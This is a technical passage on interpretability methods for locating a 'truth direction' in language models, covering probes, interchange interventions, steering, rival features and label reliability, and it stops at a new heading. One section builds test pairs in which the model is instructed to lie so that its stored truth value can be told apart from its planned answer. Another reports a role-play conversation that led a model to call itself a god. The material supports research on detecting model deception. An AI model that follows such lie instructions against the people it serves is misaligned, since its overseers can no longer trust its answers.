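
*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changing a premise changes a probe's reading for a hypothesis. Each prompt contained a premise and a hypothesis, and described each as "correct" or "incorrect". Some prompts were about pictures that the model couldn't see, so the premise was its only evidence. Others came from school science. One gave the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the winter there, followed by a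 hypothesis about whether New York's shortest day falls in December or June. The researchers trained probes on Llama-2 and OLMo models, with or without premises in the training prompts. They then changed the premise and recorded the probe's reading for the hypothesis, a value between 0 and 1.

The readings responded to premises, even with probes trained on prompts without them. Their response to a denied premise is less reassuring. The figures below are average readings in Llama-2-7B from the most accurate layer of a logistic regression probe trained on prompts with premises. Without a premise, the average was about 0.5.

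| Material | Hypothesis | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Follows from the premise | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| School science | Contradicts the premise | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pictures | Follows from the premise | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pictures | Contradicts the premise | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Calling the premise incorrect brought the probe's reading most of the way back to 0.5 for the science questions but made little difference for the pictures. A prompt that rejects "Four children are playing in some water" gives no reason to think the children are wet, yet the probe's reading for hypotheses of this kind was still 0.81. The probe seems to respond largely to what the premise mentions, whether or not the prompt affirms it.

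Schouten and colleagues turned such observations into error scores. Let $p(h)$ be the probe's reading for the hypothesis alone and $p(h; q^+)$ its reading after an affirmed premise. The premise effect is $PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$, and the scores express each error as a multiple of this effect. Two scores, $E_1$ and $E_2$, measure how far the reading moves when random characters or an unrelated premise replace the real premise. Ideally both would be zero. They were between about 0.7 and 1.2 for probes trained without premises on Llama-2-7B, so irrelevant text moved the reading roughly as much as relevant text did. Training with premises lowered them to between 0.4 and 0.8.

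The other two scores deal with denied premises:

$$E_3 = \max\left(0, \frac{p(h; q^-) - p(h)}{PE}\right), \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h; q^-) - p(h; q^+)}{PE}\right|$$

$E_3$ is zero for a model that accepts what the text says about whether the premise is true, because a denied premise then gives the hypothesis no support. $E_4$ is zero for a model that ignores what the text says and uses only its own judgment of the premise. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.9 after the affirmed premise and 0.6 after the denied one. Then $E_3$ is 0.25 and $E_4$ is 0.75, so the model mostly follows the text. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo followed the text more than the version without instruction tuning.

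They also tested for a causal link by shifting the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction. Probe readings fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premises, and rose for contradicted hypotheses. So the model uses a premise's position along the direction when it places the hypothesis, but the effect is modest, and the experiment measured probe readings rather than the model's answers.

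Newer work suggests that the framing of the text matters a great deal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction to basic science questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For questions about chakras, false answers then scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the scores. An investigator can fully trust the label "true in the story", but the model apparently doesn't represent such statements as true unless the text gives the model a role to play.

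The truth direction may also change with context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth vectors with and without added context in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle ones. Context that contradicted the model's prior knowledge turned the vector further than context that agreed with it. Each vector came from a pair of prompts telling the model to support or refute the same statement, so some of the turning may reflect the instruction rather than the statement's truth. Still, an investigator who trains a direction on premises and stories should test it separately on plain facts.

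### Statements that a model writes and people check

Atlases and arithmetic cover few topics. For more variety, researchers have people label statements written by a language model. For the CommonClaim data set, people marked statements from an early version of GPT-3 as true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark adapted it by keeping the statements that labelers agreed were true or false and removing surplus true ones, which left 4,450.

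Labelers can agree on an answer even when the question is ambiguous. The retained statement "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true, which is right in botany but wrong in cooking. The claim that platypuses, contrary to popular belief, are not venomous is correctly labeled false, since the males have venomous spurs. But a labeler who didn't know this and didn't look it up could only have reported a belief. Such labels are only as reliable as the checking behind them, and checking is hardest for the statements where a truth direction would be most useful.

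### The correctness filter

A correct label can still give the wrong target if the model's answer differs from it. The standard remedy is the correctness filter, which keeps only pairs whose base and source the model already answers correctly. Mueller and colleagues use this filter, arguing that it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a task the model can't do.

Trusted labels supply the counterfactual answers, and the filter also uses them to check the model's unaltered answers. The filter therefore needs a label on the base, which the swap itself doesn't require.

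Suppose an investigator has 100 statements and the model answers 80 correctly. Pairing each statement, as the base, with a different one as the source gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs. The filter keeps the 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs in which the model answers both statements correctly and removes the other 3,580. In 1,600 of the removed pairs, the model gets only the base wrong. Its answer to the source matches the source's trusted label, so these pairs had a usable target. In the other 1,980, the model gets the source wrong, so the trusted label and the model's answer give opposite targets. The filter therefore removes every pair that could show whether a direction carries the truth or merely the model's answer.

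Suppose the model is simply mistaken in 15 of the 20 errors, and in the other 5 it stores the correct truth value but repeats a popular misconception. Suppose also that it stores the correct value for all 80 statements it gets right, and that swaps into ordinary bases work perfectly. A direction that carries the stored truth value then produces the trusted answer for 85 of the 100 sources, and a direction that carries the answer the model is about to give produces it for 80. Filtering out the 20 errors raises both scores to 100% and removes the five statements that distinguished the two directions, which are the kind that made people want a truth direction in the first place.

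In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Gemma-2-2B answered 79.7% of 2,241 school science questions correctly, so a filter that keeps only correctly answered questions would have removed about 455 of them. The same paper found that dropping the filter lowered results by less than one percentage point on a simpler task. When bases and sources come from the same pool, the share of pairs the filter keeps is roughly the square of the model's accuracy, or 64% at an accuracy of 80% and 25% at 50%. The remaining pairs also lean towards easy questions.

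There is still good reason to filter, because in the 15 cases of honest error the trusted label is the wrong target for a swap. Training on it pushes the direction away from the value the model has stored. Filtering avoids this by giving up the cases in which truth and the model's belief differ.

### Hard cases for the definition

A falsehood that the model believes still has the trusted label "false", because the definition concerns the world, not the model's beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies such beliefs by implanting them, and counts an answer as showing belief when it contains details or assumptions that make sense only if the false claim is true. According to Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of its results, implanted facts can behave much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradict basic facts about the world stay fragile. When a believed falsehood is the source,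 a direction that works properly should make the altered model answer TRUE, but the trusted label would count this as a failure.

Retraining can create this mismatch without anyone noticing. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice. The retrained model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. Even though the facts haven't changed, labels that matched the original model's stored values may no longer match the retrained model's.

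A statement with no settled truth value can't have a trusted label, so it can't be a source. Ren and colleagues leave out subjective and widely debated questions for this reason. Lampinen and colleagues include "Do you experience qualia?", asked of a language model, among the questions that need a factual answer. But they added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. For fiction, the label depends on whether the question is about the real world or the fiction. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats definitions of words in Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages invented for the screen, as neither true nor false because they have no real-world truth value. But both languages have dictionaries, so their definitions can be checked as easily as Spanish ones.

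Statements whose truth value is unknown or missing are also doubtful as bases. Nobody knows whether "There is life under the ice of Europa" is true, but a model may well store a guess. If a statement has no truth value, the model may not store one where the swap inserts it, so a failed swap would be weak evidence about the direction.

A label from a second, stronger model meets the first half of the definition, since it doesn't depend on the output of the model under study. Sturgeon and colleagues used such labels in tests on Llama and Qwen models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the historical statements, and Claude Opus 4.7 audited them. Whether there is good reason to believe the labels depends on what else the investigator can check, such as a sample with human labels. Ren and colleagues compared their automated judgments of lying with manual ones on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement, which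 leaves about 20 disagreements. It also matters whether the two models learned from the same sources, because a misconception common in the training text of both will show up as a confident label.

Trusting the label depends much less on trusting the second model if that model also supplies something to check. If it writes a proof that Lean accepts, trust in the label depends on the proof checker and on a correct translation into English. The same would be true if the model under study had written the proof.

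## Which pairs tell truth apart from other features

Swapping a direction's value can produce the right counterfactual answer on a pair even if the direction doesn't carry truth. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true, but it is also a probable sentence, most people believe it, and a model under ordinary instructions answers TRUE when asked about it. If a direction carried one of these other features, swapping its value into the Chicago prompt could produce the same answer. A pair rules out another feature only if truth and that feature lead to different counterfactual answers.

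Let $T(s)$ be the truth value of the source $s$, $R(s)$ the value of a rival feature, and $f_b$ the base prompt's rule for turning a value into an answer. After the swap, the answer should be $f_b(T(s))$ if the direction carries truth, but it will be $f_b(R(s))$ if the direction carries the rival and the model uses the rival to answer. These answers differ only when $T(s)$ and $R(s)$ differ. So if truth and the rival agree on 90% of the sources, a direction that carries only the rival can reach 90% interchange accuracy.

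*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the investigators knew which feature competed with truth. They trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", in which each part is true half the time, until it was 99.7% accurate. DAS then found a place in the network where it could apparently swap the value of the whole formula, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%, but it was swapping only the value of C. Swapping C perfectly would score 81%. If C is true in the source, the formula is true regardless of A and B, so the swap always gives the right answer. If C is false, the swap gives the right answer only when "A and B" has the same value in base and source, which happens in 10 cases out of 16, or 62.5%. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 81%.

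Li and colleagues found the rival by looking at where the swaps failed. They sorted the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps worked, and the groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. An investigator could sort pairs of statements in the same way. If the failures are concentrated among negated statements, for example, the direction probably carries a feature that matches truth in affirmative statements but not in negated ones.

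### Rivals and the pairs that expose them

The table lists some features that could be mistaken for truth. The bases in every row but the first use the ordinary rule, "answer TRUE if the statement is true".

| Rival feature | Source | Base | Answer if truth moved | Answer if the rival moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say the word TRUE" | A true statement under the ordinary rule | Any statement under the reversed rule, "answer FALSE if the statement is true and TRUE if it is false" | FALSE | TRUE |
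| Likely text | "The city of Paris is not in France" | Any statement | FALSE | TRUE |
| What the model was told to say | A true statement after an instruction to lie | Any statement, with no instruction to lie | TRUE | FALSE |
| A quoted person's opinion | A true statement that Alice calls false | Any statement on which Alice gives an opinion | TRUE | FALSE |
| "The first number is larger" | "Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one" | Any comparison of numbers | TRUE | FALSE |

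The last column assumes that the model answers according to the rival feature. If the model ignores that feature, its answer for the base stays the same and may happen to be right. Using both true and false bases solves this problem, because no single unchanged answer can be right for both.

Under the reversed rule, the correct answer to a true statement is FALSE. This rule helps separate truth from the output word only if the base and source prompts use different rules. If both use the reversed rule, moving the word and moving the truth value from a true source statement both produce FALSE, so the pair is no better than an ordinary one. The model must also be able to follow the reversed rule without intervention, which the investigator can check on statements with trusted labels.

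Negated statements help most in telling truth apart from likely text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 assigns to it. It was r = .85 for statements about cities and −.63 for their negations. For Spanish vocabulary it was .95 and −.89. The signs differ because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. So if the sources in a set of pairs are all affirmative statements about cities, few of the pairs can show that a direction tracks likely text instead of truth.

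Negation also helps distinguish truth from what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, true and false city statements separate in one direction and their negations in the opposite one. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers, then align in layers after that. Number comparisons show a similar pattern across model sizes. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. DAS trained on affirmative pairs at the wrong layer could therefore find a direction that changes answers correctly but still encodes close association.

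Compound statements also need care, because the truth of one part can often match the truth of the whole. Marks and Tegmark built statements of the form "both this and that" from two independent claims, each true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, so that the whole is true half the time. The first claim has the same truth value as the whole statement 79% of the time. Only the other 21%, in which the first claim is true and the second false, can distinguish a direction that tracks the whole statement from one that tracks only the first claim.

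When Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's quoted opinion to their prompts, CCS picked out that opinion instead of the truth. They chose her opinions at random, which also works well for swaps because she is then wrong in half of the sources. If the model answers according to her opinion, a direction that carries it scores 100% on sources where she is right and 0% where she is wrong. The average is 50%, the same score a direction with no effect would get on a balanced set, so the investigator should report the two groups separately.

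### A source that lies

An instruction to lie can help distinguish truth from two rival features at once. For example, suppose the source prompt tells the model to answer the next question wrongly, then asks whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true. A model that obeys answers FALSE. The base prompt has no such instruction and asks about "The city of Chicago is in Canada", to which the model also answers FALSE.

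The investigator saves the activation at the full stop after the source statement, then replaces the base activation's value along the candidate direction with the saved activation's value. If the direction encodes the truth value, the base statement is now represented as true. The model should then answer TRUE, because the base prompt contains no instruction to lie, even though it answered FALSE to both unaltered prompts. If the direction instead encodes the answer the model was about to give, the model still answers FALSE.

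But FALSE is also the base's original answer, so on this pair a direction that carries the lie gives the same result as one that does nothing. Adding a pair with a true base and a false source distinguishes the two.

| Lying source | Honest base | Answer before the swap | Truth moved | Planned answer moved | Nothing moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |
| True | False | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |
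| False | True | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| False | False | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |

In each row, the counterfactual answer is the source's trusted label. Against these answers, a truth direction scores 100%, a direction that does nothing scores 50%, and a direction that carries the planned answer scores 0%. With honest sources, the planned-answer direction would also score 100%. If lying sources make up a tenth of the pairs, it scores 90% overall, so reporting only the total would hide its failure on those sources.

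The lying source is a stronger test than the reversed answer rule because it separates truth from both the word the model answers with and the claim it makes. A direction could carry the claim the model is about to make, whatever word expresses it. The reversed rule can't exclude this possibility, because under that rule an honest answer of FALSE is still a claim that the statement is true.

The instruction has to come before the statement, because language models such as Llama process text from left to right. If it comes after, the activation at the statement's full stop cannot contain the plan to lie, so the pair can't reveal a direction that represents it. The correctness filter should use the model's answer to the same statement without the instruction, because a lying source is meant to produce a wrong answer and would otherwise be filtered out.

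The choice of target matters most. For the Toronto source, the target should be TRUE, but a self-read label, taken from the model's own answer, would make it FALSE. Training on that label would fit the direction to the model's lie, and testing on it would count that error as a success. Getting the right target requires a label that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

A failure on these pairs is harder to interpret than a success, because the direction may represent the planned answer, or the instruction may have changed the truth value that the model stores for the statement. Lampinen and colleagues found such a change when a conversation led a model to play a role. Repeating the search at other layers, with lying sources among the training pairs, would show whether any direction passes.

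### What steering can and cannot separate

Marks and Tegmark restrict their study to plain factual statements, so they use no lying sources and do not examine deception or compliance with instructions. Their directions are partly protected against the rival "say TRUE" explanation because they come from statements with no question attached, so the model had no reason to prepare an answer. Their steering experiment tests whether these directions change answers on an unrelated topic.

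Each test prompt contained two solved examples about Spanish words, one false and one true, followed by a third statement for the model to judge. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's output from its value for the average false training statement to its value for the average true one. They then added the direction to the model's activations near the end of the third statement, or subtracted it from them.

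The measure is the normalized indirect effect. Let $D_F$ and $D_T$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false and true statements, and let $D_F^*$ be the average over false statements after the addition. Then

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{D_F^* - D_F}{D_T - D_F}$$

If false statements average −0.4 and true ones 0.6, an addition that raises the false average to 0.3 has an effect of 0.7, because it covers 0.7 of the gap. The formula for turning true into false swaps the two groups. Each cell in the table lists the false-to-true effect first and the true-to-false effect second.

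| Training statements | Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 / .19 | .55 / .99 |
| | Difference in means | .77 / .90 | .58 / .89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | .33 / .52 | .61 / 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | .85 / .97 | .81 / .95 |
| | CCS | .31 / .73 | .55 / .96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | .28 / .27 | .61 / .96 |
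| | Difference in means | .71 / .79 | .67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | .07 / .13 | .54 / 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | .26 / .53 | .66 / 1.03 |
| | CCS | .08 / .17 | .57 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 / .08 | .18 / .46 |
| | Difference in means | .70 / .54 | .68 / .27 |

The difference in means did best throughout in the smaller model. CCS roughly matched logistic regression, and did better at turning true into false when both were trained on cities and their negations. In the larger model, every method trained on factual statements scored at least .89 for turning true into false, so the methods are hard to tell apart on that measure.

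Adding negated statements improved the directions found from city statements, as hoped, because negation breaks the link between truth and likely text. But adding "smaller than" statements cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction from .71 to .26 in the smaller model, though it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for the drop.

The last row is the hardest to explain. Its directions come from 10,000 nonfactual texts that a Llama model wrote, each ending in either its most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. The texts are not true or false in the relevant sense, and probes fitted to them do worse than chance on data sets where truth and probability diverge. Yet in the smaller model, adding the difference in means moved answers by .70 and .54 of the full gap, close to the results for some of the truth directions.

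Marks and Tegmark point to the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the Spanish test statements. If the model's answer depends partly on how likely such a statement looks, making a false one look likely would move the answer towards TRUE. The difference in means may also have an effect because it is a large vector that mixes everything in which the two groups of texts differ. If even a small part of it points along the direction that the model uses for truth, adding the whole vector moves the answer. For instance, adding a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 to the truth direction moves the activation 3 units along that direction.

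Either way, the result shows a weakness of steering. An added vector has no source sentence, so the investigator cannot choose one in which truth and likelihood disagree. The expected answer after adding the vector is always TRUE, and both a truth direction and a likely-text direction can produce it. An interchange would distinguish the two directions if the source were, for example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'nose'", which is false but likely. This sentence should have a high value along the likely-text direction, so swapping that value into an ordinary false base would push the answer towards TRUE, although the counterfactual answer is FALSE.

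*MURANO*, a 2026 paper that presents software for such experiments, replicates only one row of the table, the difference in means for cities and their negations in the 13-billion-parameter model. It gets .88 and .98, where the original has .85 and .97. The new code estimates the direction from layer 14 and adds it around the final full stop in layers 8 to 14. Its similar results make a coding error in the original an unlikely explanation for the strong result. But the replication uses the same model and statements, so it has the same limitations, and it leaves out the likely-text direction. Probe accuracies matched less closely than the interventions, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

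### Swaps that open a new route

A likely-text direction can read one feature from the source and change another in the base. Something similar can happen even when every label is correct and every pair is well chosen. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a small network. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals $x$. Only the third value carries the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is always zero.

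Swapping along the diagonal of the first two values, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with a base of 1 and a source of 5 changes the base's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as a perfect swap would give. But the swap gets this result by reading the difference from the first value, which the network ignores, and writing it into the second, which the network never uses on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this second value dormant.

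They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Anna and Paul met for lunch, and Paul passed the salt to". The correct next word is the other name, here "Anna", and they used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. One search used the 3,072 values inside a block of the eighth layer. The block's output has only 768 values, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its inner activity have no effect on it. Another search used the main activation that passes from layer to layer, where researchers usually look for truth directions. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. Above 100%, the model favored the wrong name on average.

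| What the swap replaces | Inside the block | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Inside the block, removing the part of the direction that later weights cannot pick up eliminates most of the effect, even though that part should have had none. In the main activation, most of the effect remains after the same removal. The table suggests two checks for a truth direction. One is to remove this part and repeat the swap. A simpler check is to swap the whole activation first. If that does nothing but swapping a single direction inside it has a large effect, the direction is suspect.

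*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the removal test also rejects directions that are plainly right. In the small network, the input affects the output through the third hidden value, so (0, 0, 1) is a right direction. Part of that direction has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder with a base of 1 and a source of 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

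The objection holds for that calculation, but the result depends on scaling. The usual interchange formula needs a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the swap give the full 5. The suspicious diagonal then also gives 5, because both directions leave a remainder along the same line, so the small network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the network's distinction between working and dormant directions is artificial, since a rotation of the hidden values exchanges their roles.

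The reply makes a stronger case about the evidence from GPT-2. The direction inside the block changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They argue that measuring the effect as a percentage of the preference can mislead, because a drop in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% effect but changes no answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such contributions together would change the answer. Both arguments have merit, but for a truth direction in the main activation the practical advice is much the same either way, which is to report how many answers change.

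Makelov and colleagues also fitted directions to single pairs of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that many directions can do so for one pair. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on pairs that share no examples with the training pairs. This is good advice for truth directions too, where the test pairs should use new cities, not just new combinations of the training cities.

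### Activations that no text produces

A dormant value becomes active only when an intervention creates an activation that real text would not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that interventions often create such activations. Suppose all natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its center. The paper also found that altered activations differed measurably from natural ones in real models under three popular methods, including mean-difference vectors and Boundless DAS.

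Moving an activation outside its natural range does not matter if later layers ignore the difference, but it is harmful if the activation then produces the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. The paper builds a small network that recognizes class A through either of two hidden units, while a third unit stays inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B activation raises its score from 0 to 0.5, which makes the network classify it as A, but the entire increase comes from the third unit. Marks and Tegmark intervene in the same way, using the difference in means, so an effect of .77 or .90 does not by itself show that the model took its usual route.

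One check is to move the altered activation to the nearest point in the natural range of the target class and see whether the answer still changes. In the small network it doesn't, but this result is inconclusive because the nearest point is halfway between the two natural examples of class A, and the network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. Repeating the swap in different prompts may be a better safeguard for truth directions, since the paper shows that an unnatural activation can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

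Training can also include a penalty for unnatural activations. The penalty compares each altered activation with the average of natural activations that have the intended values. For a base statement about Chicago whose truth value has been changed to "true", this could be the average over true statements about cities. In the experiment with Alpaca, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone gave directions that transferred better to new classes. However, keeping activations close to the natural range only reduces the risk of a hidden route, and computing the averages requires trusted labels.

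### When too many explanations fit

Dormant routes arise even for a single straight direction. If the search may bend activation space in arbitrary ways, its success is no longer evidence of how the model works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Roughly, such a map can make each swap land on an activation for which the model already gives the desired answer, so the investigator attributes to the model a computation that the map performs.

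Searching for a single direction avoids the extreme case but assumes that the model stores truth along a straight line. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off accuracy against complexity without that assumption. An investigator who wants a more flexible map can at least train it on arbitrary targets too, as Arora and colleagues did for DAS. If the map learns random labels about as well as truth labels, its success on truth labels is weak evidence about how the model stores truth.

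Even a restricted search may find several answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two different algorithms for this task both matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways in total. Fewer than 2% of the networks in the wider experiment had exactly one match, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

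These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as severe in language models. Yu and colleagues found cones in which many different mixtures of vectors switch a model's answers, which suggests that the problem persists there, at least to some extent. The number of matches fell when a single toy network learned up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it then had less unused capacity.

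An obvious check on a truth direction is to train it several times from different random starts and compare the results. Directions that all pass on the held-out pairs may still give different readings on new statements, such as "There is life under the ice of Europa". It may not matter much which direction one uses if the readings match, but if they differ, perfect interchange accuracy is not enough to show which reading to trust. Another pair would then be useful, provided that someone can find out the truth value of a source on which the directions differ.

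### Interchanges that never reach the model

An interchange experiment tests a language model only if the rest of the model runs on the altered activation. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) saved activations for correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They then trained DAS to swap values between the saved activations so that a separate classifier would change its prediction, without running a language model on the altered activations. From the results for five models, they conclude that the causal effect fits within five dimensions.

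The experiment shows which dimensions the classifier responds to, but those may hold information that the model never uses. The figures also give little support for a specific number of dimensions. They measure the chance that the classifier ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and a single dimension came within 0.011 of the best result in all five models.

The remedy is to put the altered activation back, run the remaining layers and score the model's answer. Cho and colleagues did this in a separate steering test. Moving Qwen2-7B from one end of the direction to the other lowered its error rate from 61% to 52% on 617 questions not used to find the direction. A random direction and a perpendicular one each changed it by less than a percentage point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. This is modest evidence that the direction affects what the models write,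 though the researchers judged correctness by counting words shared with the reference answers.

### What people believe

TruthfulQA also helps separate truth from popular belief, because it consists of questions that many people get wrong. On these questions, Qwen2-7B's own estimate of whether an answer was true did no better than chance, at 0.48, while a simple classifier on its activations scored 0.93. But classifiers trained on TruthfulQA alone did poorly on three other sets of questions, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model. They may have partly learned to recognize answers that reject a popular claim, a feature that usually marks the correct answer on TruthfulQA but is irrelevant elsewhere. Pairs drawn from several kinds of question would show whether a classifier relies on such a feature instead of truth.

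Pairs labelled by people cannot show that a direction carries the truth rather than the labellers' beliefs. Suppose people label 1,000 sources and get 980 right. In a model that answers according to their beliefs, a direction that carries those beliefs gives the labelled answer for all 1,000. A direction that carries the truth gives it for 980. If someone finds and removes the 20 errors, both directions score 100%. Adding more labels doesn't help, because the truth direction can at best tie with the belief direction.

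Physicists in 1880 would have labelled "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" true, so a direction that tracked the actual truth would have looked slightly inaccurate to them. Choosing pairs more carefully would not have helped, because they could not have known which ones to choose. Computed labels avoid this problem, but only for sums and products that the model has also worked out.

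## Building pairs without trusted truth values

When nobody can label the source, a logical relation can determine the answer that the altered model should give. For example, a statement and its negation have opposite truth values even if nobody knows which one is true. The target can also be the model's own answer to the source, or come from a set of labels chosen because they fit together well. All of these substitutes work on questions that people can't answer, but they allow rival features that trusted labels would exclude.

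### Flipping the answer with a negation

Suppose the base is "There is life under the ice of Europa" and the source is "There is no life under the ice of Europa". Nobody knows the base's truth value, $T(b)$, but the source's truth value, $T(s)$, must be the opposite. If the unaltered model answers the base according to $T(b)$, swapping in $T(s)$ should produce the other answer. The target is therefore the opposite of the model's original answer.

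Let $p_b$ be the probability of TRUE for the unaltered base, counting only TRUE and FALSE, and let $p_{\text{new}}$ be the same probability after the swap. A loss that rewards flipping the answer is

$$L_{\text{flip}} = -(1-p_b)\log p_{\text{new}} - p_b \log(1-p_{\text{new}})$$

The loss formula doesn't use truth labels. If the model gives the Europa statement a 0.3 probability of TRUE, a swap that changes nothing has a loss of 0.95, and a swap that raises the probability to 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for this pair.

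To see which directions can achieve this, write $T = 1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $P = 1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The property $P$ is the statement's polarity. For statements about cities, the product $TP$ is 1 when the city and the country belong together, as they do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If each property contributes its own vector, the activation is roughly

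$$h = T\,\mathbf{t} + P\,\mathbf{p} + TP\,\mathbf{m}$$

Negating a statement reverses $T$ and $P$ but leaves their product unchanged, so the source differs from the base by $-2T\,\mathbf{t} - 2P\,\mathbf{p}$, with no $\mathbf{m}$ term. Negation pairs therefore exclude "close association" and most of the likely-text rival, because neither differs much between a statement and its negation.

But polarity remains a serious rival explanation. If the model works out the answer by combining the association with the polarity, moving the "not" into "The city of Chicago is in Canada" makes later layers process it as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada". This changes the answer from FALSE to TRUE, which lowers the loss. A polarity direction can change the answer this way for every pair without encoding any truth value.

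| Feature that the swap moves | Statement and negation differ in it? | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Always | Flips |
| Polarity | Always | Flips, if the model has yet to combine it with the rest |
| The answer the model plans to give | If it answers the two consistently | Flips |
| Popular belief | If people are consistent | Flips |
| Alice's opinion | If she is consistent | Flips |
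| City and country belong together | No | Stays the same |

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 study of small models, uses labels to separate truth from association. It puts each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and computes one truth direction from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones. In the notation above, these are $2\mathbf{t} + 2\mathbf{m}$ and $2\mathbf{t} - 2\mathbf{m}$, so their sum isolates truth and their difference isolates association. Both calculations require knowing which statements are true.

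Other logical relations can also rule out polarity without labels. "Fifty-two is larger than ninety-one" and "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two" have opposite truth values but the same polarity, so moving polarity from one to the other leaves the answer unchanged when it should flip. "Fifty-two is not smaller than ninety-one" has the same truth value as the first statement but the opposite polarity, so moving polarity between those two flips an answer that should stay the same. Reversing the order also works for comparisons that nobody can settle, such as which of two research plans is better, as long as ties are impossible.

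However, no set of logical relations can rule out a consistent rival to truth. A physicist in 1880 who believed in the aether would also have rejected the claim that it did not exist. If a direction represented that physicist's beliefs and the model answered according to them, every swap would give the expected result.

### How models handle "not"

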